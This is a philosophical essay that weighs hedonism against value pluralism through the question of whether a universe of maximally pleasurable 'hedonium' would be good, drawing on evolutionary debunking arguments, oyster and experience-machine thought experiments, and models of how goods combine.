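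Brand's experience is good evidence that pain moves people in a way that information does not. A nihilist could accept this and still deny that anyone has a reason to end pain, though it is hard to believe he would keep denying it while being burned. Carlsmith grants that our convictions about pleasure, and even more about pain, are unusually strong. But he thinks a very strong conviction can come from the same kind of source as Wendell's conviction about the kidnapping.

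Sinhababu answers the worry about detecting value with a second argument, meant to show that goodness and pleasure are the same thing. On his account, something is good if it should please every possible being that has moral feelings. He holds that feelings should be accurate, and that an accurate feeling resembles its object, as a portrait resembles its sitter. Hope is pleasant, so it is accurate when its object is pleasure, and he concludes that everyone should hope for pleasure. The weak step is the claim that accurate feelings resemble their objects. A hiker's fear of a bear seems accurate if the bear is dangerous, even if the bear feels no fear.

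The claim that pleasure is good is also vague. It might mean only that pleasure is welcome, other things equal, and that people often come to want it, which almost nobody disputes. Hedonism needs the much stronger claims that more pleasure is always better, that it is a mistake not to value some pleasures, and that no experience without pleasure is worth having for its own sake. Someone can enjoy a bath as much as anybody and see no reason to make it last for a million years. She can be right about how the bath feels and still disagree with hedonists about how much that feeling should count in a life, and she can't settle that disagreement by introspection.

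A hedonist could reply that a longer bath contains more of the same good feeling, so anyone who values one hour of it should value two. This appeal to consistency is reasonable, but people can dispute it, and a hedonist who relies on it gives up the idea that we know the conclusion just by feeling pleasure.

Even if all these replies succeeded, they would show only that pleasure is good. Sinhababu says that introspection produces beliefs only about experience. So if a friendship had some value beyond the feelings of the two friends, introspection would not detect it, and this failure is no evidence that the value doesn't exist. To show that only pleasure is good, a hedonist also has to discredit the other ways people come to believe that things are good.

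### Explaining away the other goods

The evolutionary argument was first applied to a narrower question. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought it was rational to pursue one's own good and also rational to pursue everyone's good impartially, and he despaired of deciding between them. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, argue that evolution can settle the matter in favor of impartiality. Natural selection explains why people favor themselves and their relatives, but not equal concern for strangers, which would usually have left our ancestors with fewer descendants. De Lazari-Radek and Singer therefore think we more likely came to believe in impartiality by reasoning.

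In a later reply to critics, Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, call this argument "persuasive but not decisive". It is about whose good matters, and somebody could accept it while believing that everyone's knowledge and friendships are good in themselves. Sinhababu uses a similar argument against every moral belief that doesn't come from introspection. Applied to the goods on a pluralist's list, it goes roughly like this:

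1. We shouldn't trust a belief if we would probably hold it whether or not it was true.
2. Because of evolution and culture, we would probably believe that friendship, knowledge and achievement are good in themselves whether or not they are.
3. Our belief that pleasure is good and pain is bad has a more reliable source.
4. So we should trust only our belief about pleasure and pain.

For example, people who cared about their friends for their friends' sake probably got more help when food ran short. Their descendants would be inclined to think friendship is good in itself, even if it were only a useful way to stay alive and happy.

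Sinhababu also appeals to disagreement. Many societies have thought it right to slaughter their neighbors, and others have thought it monstrous, so the process that produces these beliefs must often mislead people. This disagreement is strong evidence of error about how to treat outsiders. But a society that saw no value in friendship is much harder to think of, and a pluralist may say that beliefs about friendship come from a different and better process.

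How we divide up the processes that produce moral beliefs can greatly change how reliable those beliefs appear. Suppose half of a man's 1,000 moral beliefs are true. If they all come from one process, each has a 50 per cent chance of being true. But if his 100 beliefs about friendship come from a separate process, and 90 of them are true, those beliefs are 90 per cent reliable and the rest only about 46 per cent. Nobody can check such figures without first knowing which moral beliefs are true. So disagreement about genocide can't do much by itself to discredit beliefs about friendship, and most of the case against them has to come from arguments about evolution.

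In *Evolution and Impartiality*, Kahane (2014) replies to de Lazari-Radek and Singer that evolution explains our belief that pain is bad better than it explains almost any other evaluative belief. He quotes the philosopher Sharon Street, who asks us to imagine a creature that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking. Such a creature would not leave many descendants, so evolution would have led us to think pain was bad whether or not it was. By the debunkers' own standard, we should then stop trusting that belief. Kahane adds that evolution couldn't have made our ancestors usefully selfish without also giving them some idea of what was good for them, which surely included avoiding pain.

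The views of the good life most likely to survive this test are ones that would have been useless to our ancestors. Kahane's examples include ascetic contemplation of deep philosophical truths and celibate communion with God. A civilization that rejected every belief it owed to evolution might therefore fill its galaxies with minds devoted to these pursuits instead of hedonium. Kahane doesn't recommend this. He thinks hedonists would reject such a conclusion because they find it obvious that suffering is bad, but that they would then have little basis for objecting when other people appeal to what seems obvious to them.

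An obvious reply to the evolutionary argument is that we can feel for ourselves that pain is bad, so we don't just inherit that belief. Katz (2008) finds it hard to see how anyone could discredit this apparent perception by tracing it to our emotional reactions, as philosophers have tried to do with other moral judgements. Kahane answers that knowing what pain is like is different from knowing that it is bad. Evolution also explains why a person in pain would be strongly disposed to think it is bad, so it is hard to be confident that this belief comes from introspection alone. If hedonists need introspection to defend the value of pleasure against the evolutionary argument, they need the acquaintance argument to work first.

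Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, challenges Kahane's account of how the belief that pain is bad arose. An animal that hates pain is already motivated to avoid it, so the belief would hardly help it survive. Evolution would have to explain the hatred instead, but Bramble suggests that our earliest ancestors may have felt no pain when injured, though they would have hated any pain they did feel. Mutants that felt pain when injured would then have taken more care and left more descendants. Natural selection would therefore explain why injuries hurt but not why animals hate pain, and Bramble thinks they may hate it because it really is bad.

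Bramble admits that pain and the hatred of it could have evolved together, as an efficient alarm for many different dangers. If they did, he says, the debunking argument would succeed. He doubts this account because any feeling could have served as the alarm, yet pain seems to merit our hatred in a way that other feelings do not. This is another appeal to introspection, so Kahane's doubt applies to it too. Bramble's own account is possible, but it requires very simple animals to have responded to an objective fact about value, and there is no independent evidence that they did.

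One could also avoid Kahane's objection by giving up the idea that value is objective. Pain would then be bad because we hate it, and it wouldn't matter that evolution made us hate it. But friendship would be good for the same sort of reason, at least for people who want friends for their own sake, so this reply preserves the value of pleasure only by accepting that other things are good too.

This debate is mostly about pain, but the case for hedonium depends on the claim that pleasure is good. If the only belief to survive were that pain is bad, a civilization would have no reason to put anything in an empty galaxy, which already contains no pain. Bramble says that similar points apply to pleasure, but broken bones are a more compelling example than hot baths.

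Suppose, though, that the argument does discredit our beliefs about friendship and knowledge but spares our belief about pleasure. Kahane stresses that debunking a belief removes our justification for it without showing that it is false. The nurse should then have no opinion on whether friendship is good in itself, rather than conclude that it isn't. A hedonist could answer that if the nurse has no evidence at all, friendship is as likely to be bad in itself as good. These possibilities would cancel out, leaving her only pleasure to go by.

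This is probably the best argument from debunking to hedonium, because it doesn't require proving that friendship is worthless. But it works only if the debunking is complete. If the nurse's sense that friendship matters keeps even a little credibility, the possibilities no longer cancel, and she has some reason to doubt that a universe without friends is the best one.

### One value in place of many

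A hedonist can also take ordinary judgements seriously and try to explain them. Friends make us happy, and knowledge saves us from unpleasant surprises. Even honesty mostly pays off in this way, because people who can trust each other have less to fear. The simplicity argument is:

1. In ordinary life, the things we value usually bring pleasure or prevent pain.
2. So hedonism explains nearly all our ordinary judgements about value.
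3. If two theories explain our judgements about equally well, we should prefer the simpler one.
4. Hedonism is simpler than pluralism, so we should accept that only pleasure is good in itself.

In her dissertation, *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism* (2008, under the name Hewitt), Rawlette argues that hedonistic utilitarianism conflicts with common moral intuitions much less than critics think in the situations people actually face. She also cites research by Michel Cabanac and others in which people rated physical and mental pleasures and displeasures on a common scale. The options they later chose tended to be those with the highest total rating. This suggests that pleasure explains a good deal of what people choose, though not that they value nothing else.

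When hedonism implies something odd, its defenders can often explain why it seems odd. Singer and de Lazari-Radek accept that someone who prefers strawberry sorbet but knowingly chooses toffee does something slightly wrong, if nobody else is affected. They admit that many people will find this absurd. But they suggest that people are happier when others leave them alone in such matters, and that we save moral criticism for occasions when more is at stake. They can explain our reluctance to criticize the choice this way without supposing that freedom of choice is good in itself.

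Sinhababu gives simplicity a more limited role. He first argues that pleasure is the only good we have reliable evidence for. He then concludes that goodness and pleasure are the same thing, much as chemists concluded that water is H₂O without testing all of it. The comparison is partly fair, but chemists had no samples of water that seemed to be made of something else. Pluralists think many goods seem to be something other than pleasure, so Sinhababu needs his debunking argument to succeed before he can equate goodness with pleasure.

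The main trouble with the simplicity argument is that pleasure and other goods usually come together, so ordinary life gives us few chances to tell which of them we value. Suppose a good week with friends contains 8 units of pleasure and 8 of friendship, and a bad week contains 2 of each. A rule that counts only pleasure scores the weeks 8 and 2. So does a rule that takes the smaller of the two numbers, under which neither good is worth anything without the other.

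| | Pleasure | Friendship | Value if only pleasure counts | Value if the smaller number counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad week | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Good week | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Hedonium | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |

A rule that counts only pleasure and a rule that also counts friendship agree whenever the two rise and fall together, but they disagree completely about hedonium. The pleasure-only rule is simpler, but that is a weak reason to trust it so far outside our experience. Newton's laws are simpler than Einstein's and predict the path of a thrown ball just as well, but they are badly wrong near the speed of light.

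Hedonists can reply that our intuitions are least reliable in extreme cases. Nobody has seen hedonium, and people who picture it may be reacting to the boredom they would feel looking at it. It seems better to trust a theory that works well in familiar cases than a feeling about something so strange. This is a good reason not to treat our dislike of hedonium as decisive, but it doesn't make hedonism any more reliable, because the theory has also been shown to work only in familiar cases.

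Other simple theories also fit those cases. Preference utilitarianism relies on a single value, the satisfaction of preferences. Since people mostly want pleasure, friends and knowledge, this theory explains ordinary judgements at least as well as hedonism does, but it doesn't lead to hedonium.

This argument is also in tension with the evolutionary one. A hedonist who says that our ordinary judgements are poor evidence about what is good, because they are products of evolution and culture, can't also claim much support from their agreement with hedonism. If she treats them as good evidence instead, she has to include the judgement that friendship matters for its own sake, which many people still make after noticing how much they enjoy their friends' company.

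Simplicity is most persuasive to someone who thinks there are objective facts about value and that a good theory of them will be simple, like a good theory in physics. Carlsmith asks why a person who doesn't believe in such facts should keep systematizing her values once the results become uncomfortable. She might do so because she cares about consistency or distrusts values she can't explain. These reasons leave open how much weight ideal reflection should give to simplicity. A pluralist can be consistent too, and if the nurse prefers a single value because she likes tidy principles, another careful person might not share that preference.

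## What pluralists find missing from a world of pure pleasure

Pluralists usually argue that pleasure is not the only good by describing a life that has plenty of pleasure but lacks something else, and asking whether anyone should want that life. The lives in the best-known examples lack different things, so someone who dislikes them all may have a different objection to each.

### A life without memory or thought

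In Plato's *Philebus* (in the 1925 translation), Socrates asks Protarchus, who is defending pleasure, whether he would like to spend his whole life enjoying the greatest pleasures. Protarchus says that he would, and that he would need nothing else. Socrates then takes away his mind. Without knowledge or true opinion, Protarchus wouldn't know that he was enjoying himself. Without memory he couldn't recall ever having enjoyed anything, and without the power to calculate he couldn't tell that he would enjoy anything later. Socrates says that this would be the life of an oyster, and Protarchus is speechless. The argument is:

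1. If pleasure is the good, a life of the greatest pleasures needs nothing else.
2. Without memory and thought, a life of the greatest pleasures is not worth choosing.
3. So pleasure is not the good.

Socrates then applies the same test to a life of perfect knowledge without pleasure or pain. Protarchus doesn't want that life either, and says everyone would prefer a mixture of pleasure and knowledge. So the test counts as much against a universe of minds that have knowledge but no feelings as it does against hedonium.

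A hedonist can accept much of this, because memory and foresight bring pleasures of their own. A woman who looks forward to a holiday and later remembers it fondly enjoys it before, during and after. If Protarchus wants his mind back for such pleasures, he is asking for more pleasure. Socrates has supposedly ruled this out by granting him the greatest pleasures, but that is easy to forget when picturing the life of an oyster.

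It is also unclear what Socrates means by saying that Protarchus wouldn't know he was enjoying himself. A baby can enjoy warm milk without thinking that she is enjoying it. But if Socrates means that the oyster is completely unaware of its pleasure, then it probably feels no pleasure, even though the example was supposed to remove everything except pleasure.

Socrates adds that anyone who chose differently would be acting from ignorance or "some unfortunate necessity". In effect, he predicts that everyone who thinks clearly will agree. But Carlsmith reports that a decent number of people, including several of his friends, endorse either endlessly repeated bliss or a life of simulated experience. Although he admits that his social circle is unusual, it would be hard to show that all these people are ignorant of something.

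### A faint pleasure that never ends

In a guidebook to John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism*, Crisp (1997) imagines a soul in heaven choosing between two lives. One is the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will be successful, cheerful and popular, and will die at 77. The other is the life of an oyster, which will feel only a mild sensual pleasure, like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath, but can live as long as the soul likes.

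If pleasures add up, a long enough oyster life is better than Haydn's. If one of Haydn's days contains 100,000 times as much pleasure as one of the oyster's, the oyster's total will exceed his after 7.7 million years. Many people think the oyster's life could never be better than Haydn's, however long it lasted.

Crisp notes that hedonism shares this problem with many other theories that measure all goods on one scale. Suppose a pluralist gives Haydn extra credit for his music and his friendships, so that each of his days is worth ten million of the oyster's. The oyster then needs 770 million years to catch up. So someone who thinks it never could is rejecting the idea that small goods add up without limit. She may be right, but she hasn't shown that anything besides pleasure is good.

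The Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart was a pluralist who accepted this kind of conclusion. *Love and Ethics in the Works of J. M. E. McTaggart* (Bieber, 2014) describes how he compared two lives. The first is long and contains knowledge, virtue, love and every other good in large amounts. The second contains only a slight surplus of pleasure over pain, but McTaggart thought it would have more value if it lasted long enough. He knew that some moralists would find such conclusions repugnant, but he saw no reason to think that "repugnance in this case would be right" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *John M. E. McTaggart*).

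McTaggart also suggested that a large enough amount of love would be better than any possible amount of pleasure, knowledge or virtue. The value of those other goods might approach a ceiling as their quantity grew, while the value of love kept rising. This view can be consistent with his judgement about the long, dull life, although the two seem to conflict. Suppose no amount of pleasure can be worth more than 100. A very long life of faint pleasure could then be worth more than a life that contains every good and is worth 60, but it could never be worth more than a life in which the love alone is worth 150.

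It is less clear what McTaggart should have thought about hedonium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he judged a universe by the total value in it. If the ceiling on pleasure applies to each mind separately, enough blissful minds could still outweigh any finite amount of love.

*Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32*, a blog post, argues for choosing the oyster's life from three premises:

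1. If you make every day of a life better and then add more good days at the end, you make the life better.
2. If one life has a million times the average daily well-being of another, a million times the total, and a more equal distribution, it is the better life.
3. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Suppose Haydn has 100,000 units of well-being a day and the oyster has 0.1. The first premise implies that Haydn's life improves if each of his days rises to 100,010 and he also gains an enormous number of days that are only just better than nothing. If there are enough of these extra days, an oyster life of the same length has more than a million times the total and average well-being of Haydn's extended life, and its well-being is spread more evenly. The second premise then implies that the oyster's life is better than Haydn's extended life, and the third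 that it is also better than his original one.

The first and third premises are hard to deny. The second is plausible for lives that contain the same kinds of things, but the oyster never writes a symphony or feels great joy. Crisp uses the example to ask whether enough faint pleasure can make up for that, so anyone who prefers Haydn's life already has a reason to doubt the second premise.

In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit imagines a similar choice. He could have a "Century of Ecstasy", a hundred more years of extremely high quality, or a "Drab Eternity", an endless life in which nothing is bad but the only good things are muzak and potatoes. Parfit prefers the century, and thinks no amount of drab existence could be as good for him.

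Parfit admits that a view like this is hard to defend. Haydn's music is nearly as good as Mozart's, other music is nearly as good as Haydn's, and so on in small steps down to muzak. If a large enough quantity can make up for each small loss of quality, enough muzak can, it seems, make up for losing Mozart. To avoid this conclusion, a defender of the view must hold that at some step no quantity of the slightly worse music could make up for the loss. Parfit says it sometimes seems crazy to him to think that losing the best things makes the world worse even when people gain a great deal overall, but he sees no other way to resist the argument.

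Neither example closely matches hedonium, because the endless pleasure in both is faint. If hedonium is ecstatic, Parfit's preference for ecstasy over drabness may count in its favor. Crisp presents Mill as answering the oyster problem by claiming that some pleasures are better in kind than others, whatever their quantity. A hedonist who agrees with Mill can reject the oyster's life and still want to fill the universe with the best kind of pleasure. The oyster is a bigger problem for someone who would settle for vast numbers of mild pleasures, as Trammell's space-faring robots would.

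### Experience cut off from the world

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You might seem to fall in love or write a great novel while you lay connected to it. You would have a full mental life, with thoughts, memories and a wide range of feelings, but you wouldn't have written a novel and nobody would love you.

Most philosophers say they would stay out of the experience machine, but there are many reasons to stay out, so their answers don't show what they think makes a life good. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions, including whether they would enter the machine. A hedonist might say no because her young children need her, and a pluralist in constant pain might say yes.

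The same survey asked about theories of well-being. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers agree with critics that the answer options often overlapped and didn't cover every view. Someone might think, for instance, that friendship is good in itself but only when the friends enjoy it. This person isn't a hedonist, but would also reject a list of goods on which friendship counts regardless of how anyone feels.

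People may also refuse to enter because they prefer whatever life they already have. Pummer credits the philosopher Felipe De Brigard with raising this worry about status quo bias in 2010. De Brigard asked people to imagine learning that they were already in a machine, and many wanted to stay connected. Dan Weijers later asked people to choose on behalf of a stranger who had spent half his life in a machine and half outside it, and their answers were fairly evenly divided. Someone who would neither enter the machine nor leave it may value the life she knows, whether or not it is real.

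These experiments make people's refusal to enter the machine weaker evidence that they value reality, but they don't show that reality has no value. A man who discovers he has always been in a machine may stay because all his memories are from there, or because he fears his real life is awful, and he could still think it a pity that his friends never existed.

Pummer describes an improved version of the example, devised by Crisp, who has since defended hedonism. Life A contains much pleasure, along with knowledge, friendship, love and an appreciation of beauty. Life B feels exactly the same, but a supercomputer simulates all of it. Nobody has to leave a familiar life behind or trust a machine that might break down. Hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good because they contain the same pleasure. Pummer finds it intuitive that A is better, although he goes on to raise a challenge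 for pluralists.

If A is better, hedonism is false. This example supports pluralism more directly than any other, because it keeps pleasure fixed and changes something else. But it leaves open how much better A is. A pluralist who thinks A is 1 per cent better could still choose hedonium if it produced a thousand times as much pleasure from the same resources.

We also can't tell from the comparison what makes A better, because A has several things that B lacks. Perhaps what matters is getting what you want, and the person in B wants real friends but doesn't have them. On that view, there might be nothing wrong with hedonium, since a mind that wants only its own bliss already has everything it wants. But if friendship itself matters, hedonium lacks something important whether or not any mind wants it.

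Someone could also think lives A and B are equally good and still reject hedonium. Life B includes the experience of having friends and understanding things, while hedonium may not include even that. Someone who thinks only experience matters could hold that a life needs many kinds of experience, and that no amount of one kind can replace the others.

### One perfect experience, repeated

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, imagines a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds one highly optimized experience and replays it forever. He thinks such a future would contain almost nothing of worth.

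This mind can't get bored, so the repetition isn't tedious for it. Yudkowsky's objection must be that novelty is valuable for its own sake, or that repeating an experience makes it worth less. He would accept the first, because he regards the human wish for a steady supply of new things as a value in its own right. He thinks most possible agents wouldn't share this wish. They would explore only as long as exploring helped them reach their goals, and would then repeat the best option they had found. A hedonist might therefore distrust the wish for novelty, but Yudkowsky thinks that it is ours and that we should protect it.

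Repetition is worse the faster the value of each new run falls. Suppose the first run is worth 100 units. A hedonist counts 100 for every run, so a billion runs are worth 100 billion. If each run is worth half as much as the one before, the total can never exceed 200. If only the first run counts, the total stays at 100. On the last two views, the mind wastes nearly all of its future, but the first run keeps its full value. When Yudkowsky calls such a future "null", he must mean either that its value is tiny compared with what might have been, or that repetition also spoils the earlier runs.

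A universe of hedonium might not contain any mind that has the same experience twice. An engineer could make a billion separate minds that each have the perfect experience once, just as a thousand children can each see the sea for the first time. The ordinary human dislike of repetition is about repetition within a single life, so it gives no obvious reason to object to these minds.

Someone could still object that the universe as a whole would be monotonous. People do care about variety for its own sake, for example when they regret the loss of a language they don't speak. But this objection is about the collection of minds, and the monotony makes nobody in it worse off. Making each mind slightly different probably wouldn't answer the objection, because such small differences wouldn't add interesting variety.

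Yudkowsky also describes a mind that, like a person in an experience machine, feels as though it is making discoveries, finding the perfect lover and helping a friend, while doing none of these things. In another of his examples, an agent makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them. Few people would want that future, just as Protarchus didn't want a life of knowledge without pleasure. These examples create a difficulty for Yudkowsky because they support several different requirements for a good future, and a person can accept one without accepting the rest.

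### Which loss matters

Hedonium may lack everything that these examples take away:

| | Pleasure | Memory and thought | Variety | Contact with reality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Socrates's oyster | The greatest pleasures | None | Unclear | Unclear |
| Crisp's oyster | Faint but endless | Very little | None | Some |
| Life B | The same as in a good real life | Full | Full | Very little |
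| Yudkowsky's replaying mind | One optimal experience | Everything except boredom | None | Unclear |
| Hedonium | As much as the resources allow | Perhaps none | Perhaps none | Perhaps none |

Hedonium lacks memory and thought, variety, and contact with reality, and it may also lack a continuing person. When people reject it, we can't tell which of these losses they mind. If each of these four can be present or absent, there are sixteen possible combinations, and the famous examples cover only a few of them.

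Adding the missing goods back one at a time would be more informative. Letting the minds in the hedonium remember their earlier bliss may not help much if every moment has been the same. If the bliss also varied, like an endless piece of music that never repeats, some critics would be satisfied. Others would want the minds to understand something true or to have each other for company. Variety may take few extra resources, but friendship needs at least two minds capable of it, and these could take up far more. A hedonist might happily agree to add variety but refuse to add friendship.

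Socrates asks Protarchus whether he would choose the oyster's life, and Crisp asks which life would be best for the soul that is choosing. Readers who consider these questions may imagine becoming an oyster and losing themselves, which Pearce says helps put people off hedonium. But nobody would lose themselves if hedonium filled an uninhabited galaxy. In that case, we should ask whether it would be good for the hedonium minds to exist, just as someone can be glad that a mouse is happy without wanting to become one.

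A pluralist might agree that a galaxy of hedonium is better than an empty one and still object that a galaxy of people who know and love each other would be better. Most of the examples compare a life of pleasure with a rich human life, so they are of little help in judging how either compares with nothing.

### Bliss and numbers that nobody can picture

Hedonists often reply that we reject these lives because we can't imagine them properly. Nobody has felt the greatest possible pleasure, and few people can feel the difference between a million years and a billion. When we read about the oyster, we picture a long, dull life and compare it with the vivid details of Haydn's.

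Parfit gives a closely related example of an enormous population whose members have only muzak and potatoes. *The Repugnant Conclusion Isn't*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the apparent problem with this example a failure of imagination, and suggests that readers may be picturing something like the life of a medieval peasant. Such a life would contain hunger and disease, but Parfit stipulates that these lives contain nothing bad.

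This is a good reason to be less confident about the oyster and about hedonium, but it does much less to weaken the comparison of A with B. That comparison involves only two lives, which last equally long and contain familiar kinds of pleasure, so a reader who thinks that A is better can't have gone wrong by misjudging an enormous number or an unfamiliar feeling.

The reply also creates a difficulty for hedonists, because if we can't imagine hedonium well enough to see that it is bad, we can't see that it is wonderful either. Mill thought we should compare two pleasures by asking people who have experienced both. This may be impossible with hedonium. Socrates noticed that a mind without memory can't recall its past pleasures, so nobody could come back from being hedonium and tell us what it was like. A person could perhaps feel the same bliss while keeping her memory, and report on it afterwards.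 But she would be describing bliss together with memory, and Socrates never denied that this combination is good.

Another common reply is that we imagine how bored we would be in the oyster's place. Crisp specifies that the oyster enjoys its ten-millionth bask as much as its first, but most of us would be desperate to get out of a warm bath within a day, and that is hard to set aside. This probably explains much of the reaction to both the oyster and the replaying mind, but it doesn't apply to life B, because that life is exactly as interesting from the inside as life A.

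It also doesn't fully explain the other cases. Suppose a father learns that his daughter will spend her life contentedly watching the same one-minute film, forgetting each time that she has seen it. She will never be bored, and a doctor assures him that no other life would give her more pleasure. He may be sorry anyway. A hedonist can say that he is still imagining her boredom, or that he will miss her company. But after thinking about both possibilities, he might insist that he is sorry because there is so much she will never know or do. His judgement could be mistaken, but it isn't obviously a failure of imagination.

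The pluralists' strongest case is therefore the comparison of A and B, which neither of these replies can explain away. But it is also the comparison least like the hedonium case, because the two lives contain equal pleasure. A pluralist who thinks real friends and real knowledge make A twice as good as B still has to explain why ten thousand times as much pleasure wouldn't make up for losing them.

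## Whether missing goods can cancel a vast amount of pleasure

A pluralist who thinks a universe of hedonium would be close to worthless must believe either that pleasure loses most of its value when the other goods are missing, or that more pleasure stops adding value once there is enough of it. Both are claims about how goods combine, and a pluralist need not accept either.

Suppose a unit of resources gives a rich civilization 1 point each of pleasure, knowledge, friendship and achievement. The same unit spent on hedonium gives 1,000 points of pleasure and nothing else. If we add the points, hedonium scores 1,000 and the rich civilization scores 4, so a pluralist who adds will want to fill the universe with hedonium, as a hedonist would. If we multiply them, hedonium scores 0 and the rich civilization scores 1.

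We could also add the four goods with equal weight but cap each at a quarter of the greatest possible value. A rich civilization with enough resources would get close to all four caps, while hedonium would reach only the cap on pleasure. A hedonium future would then be poor but not nearly worthless, since a guarantee of it would be better than a one-in-five chance of the best future and a four-in-five chance of extinction.

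These verdicts can change if the hedonium is slightly impure. Suppose its minds faintly understand their world and each other, and have small achievements, so that they score 0.1 on each of the other three goods.

| Rule | Rich civilization | Pure hedonium | Slightly impure hedonium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add the points | 4 | 1,000 | 1,000.3 |
| Multiply the points | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Add, with a ceiling on each good (share of the maximum, given vast resources) | Close to 1 | At most 0.25 | Close to 1 |

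Under multiplication, the enormous pleasure now makes up for the shortage of everything else. Under the rule with ceilings, billions of galaxies of faint friendship come close to the ceiling on friendship. A pluralist who finds the impure hedonium almost as bad as the pure kind needs a stricter rule, such as multiplication with a ceiling on how much pleasure counts in each unit. If pleasure could count for no more than 1, the impure hedonium would score 0.001.

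### Moore's organic unities

Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, notes that the simplest way to work out how well a person's whole life goes is to add up how well each of her days goes. Moore (1903), in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, warned against assuming that values add up like this. He thought a whole could be worth much more or much less than the sum of its parts, and he called such wholes organic. For example, he thought that a beautiful object nobody is aware of has little or no value, and that consciousness isn't worth much by itself, since people are conscious of plenty of dull things. But he thought the consciousness of a beautiful object was very good.

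This is less help in resisting the score of 1,000 to 4 than it seems, because Moore also insisted that a part has exactly the same value inside a whole as outside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* explains that if two parts are worth a and b, and combining them creates an extra value c, he took the total to be a + b + c. Removing the second part removes b and c but leaves a unchanged. So on his account, hedonium can miss out on extra value because it lacks knowledge, but this lack can't cancel the value of its pleasure.

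The bonus would also have to be very large. If each point of bare pleasure is worth 1, hedonium is worth 1,000 per unit of resources. For that to be only 1 per cent of the rich civilization's value, the combination of goods there would have to be worth about 100,000 per unit.

Moore could have reached a low verdict on hedonium more easily, because he thought that pleasure by itself had little value and perhaps none. (He thought pain was a very great evil.) But that verdict would rest on his low opinion of pleasure, and organic unities would only explain how the enjoyment of beauty can still be so valuable. The philosopher Thomas Hurka has described another way to understand such unities, on which pleasure itself becomes more valuable when it is combined with the right things. That may fit better with how people think about a joke shared with a friend. But both accounts always allow the same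 total values, so the choice between them doesn't affect the verdict on hedonium.

Many philosophers regard Moore's principle as fundamental to ethics, although *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on it and examines the method of isolation that goes with it. In this method, we imagine a thing existing entirely alone and ask how good it would be. Applying it to pleasure is close to asking what we think of hedonium. If someone concludes that bare pleasure is worth almost nothing because a universe of it seems worthless, they can't then use that conclusion as a reason to reject hedonium.

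### Value as a product of many factors

If the value of a future is found by multiplying its goods together, a missing good would cancel the pleasure. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that this value may be something like a product of happiness, autonomy, diversity and other factors. A future of happy, free clones could then be far from ideal because it lacked diversity, as could a future of happy, diverse drones because nobody in it was free.

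In their toy model, each factor is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and the value of the future is the product of the factors. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the average future is worth only about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. One low factor can be enough to ruin a future. For example, six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.021.

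To make this plausible, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a person whose life is going well in every respect except that she has chronic pain or severe depression. Her well-being may be closer to that of an ordinary life than to that of the best lives today. This is true, but a hedonist would expect it too, because pain is bad in itself and also stops her enjoying her friends and her work. The example shows that one problem can spoil the benefits of other things, but not that pleasure loses its value without friends. A hedonium mind isn't lonely, and its lack of friends doesn't make its bliss any less pleasant.

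The numbers in the model also depend on how we count the factors and what we treat as a full score for happiness. If we split friendship into two factors, friendship and romantic love, the average future loses half its value, though nothing about the future has changed. If a full score means the happiness of hedonium, the rich civilization scores only 0.001 for happiness, and its value is at most 0.001 even if it is otherwise perfect. A pluralist who wants to condemn hedonium and admire rich lives has to say that happiness reaches nearly its full score at levels far below what is possible.

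Hedonists usually multiply a pleasure's intensity by its duration, so multiplying isn't strange in itself. But a pleasure has to last for some time to exist, and it can exist without knowledge or friends. So pluralists need a further reason to treat friendship as a multiplier rather than as another good to add.

### Lopsided lives

Pummer raises a problem for pluralists by considering lives that are roughly the opposite of hedonium. A scholar's life, for example, might be full of knowledge and friendship but contain no pleasure and a great deal of pain. Many people think there is a limit to how good such a life could be, however much knowledge and friendship it contained, but this view is surprisingly hard for a pluralist to hold.

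She could say that the limit applies only to lives with at least a certain amount of pain. But suppose two scholars have identical lives, except that the first is just below that amount and the second has one extra drop of pain that takes her up to it. If we give them both the same enormous increase in knowledge and friendship, the first life can become as good as we like while the second stays under the limit. Pummer finds it very hard to believe that a drop of pain could matter so much, and calls this hypersensitivity. Saying that the threshold is vague may not help, because on what is arguably the standard theory of vagueness, the threshold still separates some pair of nearly identical lives, although there is no fact about which pair.

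Alternatively, the pluralist could put a ceiling on what knowledge and friendship can contribute to any life. In Pummer's example the ceiling is 1,000. Increasing a life's other goods from 5 units to 200 adds 699 to its well-being, but increasing them from 500 units to 20 million adds less than 0.01. He thinks it implausible that the second increase should add almost nothing when the first adds so much. He suggests that problems like these may lead us back to simple theories of well-being, and probably to hedonism.

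The same difficulties arise when we apply the three rules to hedonium. Suppose a pluralist thinks that a mind without knowledge, friendship or achievement can have only limited well-being, no matter how much pleasure it feels. Addition contradicts this view. Multiplication fits it but is too sensitive to tiny differences in the other goods. If two minds each have a quadrillion points of pleasure, one with none of the other goods scores 0, while one with a thousandth of a point of each scores a million. A ceiling on pleasure avoids both problems, but then a huge increase in bliss can add almost nothing to well-being.

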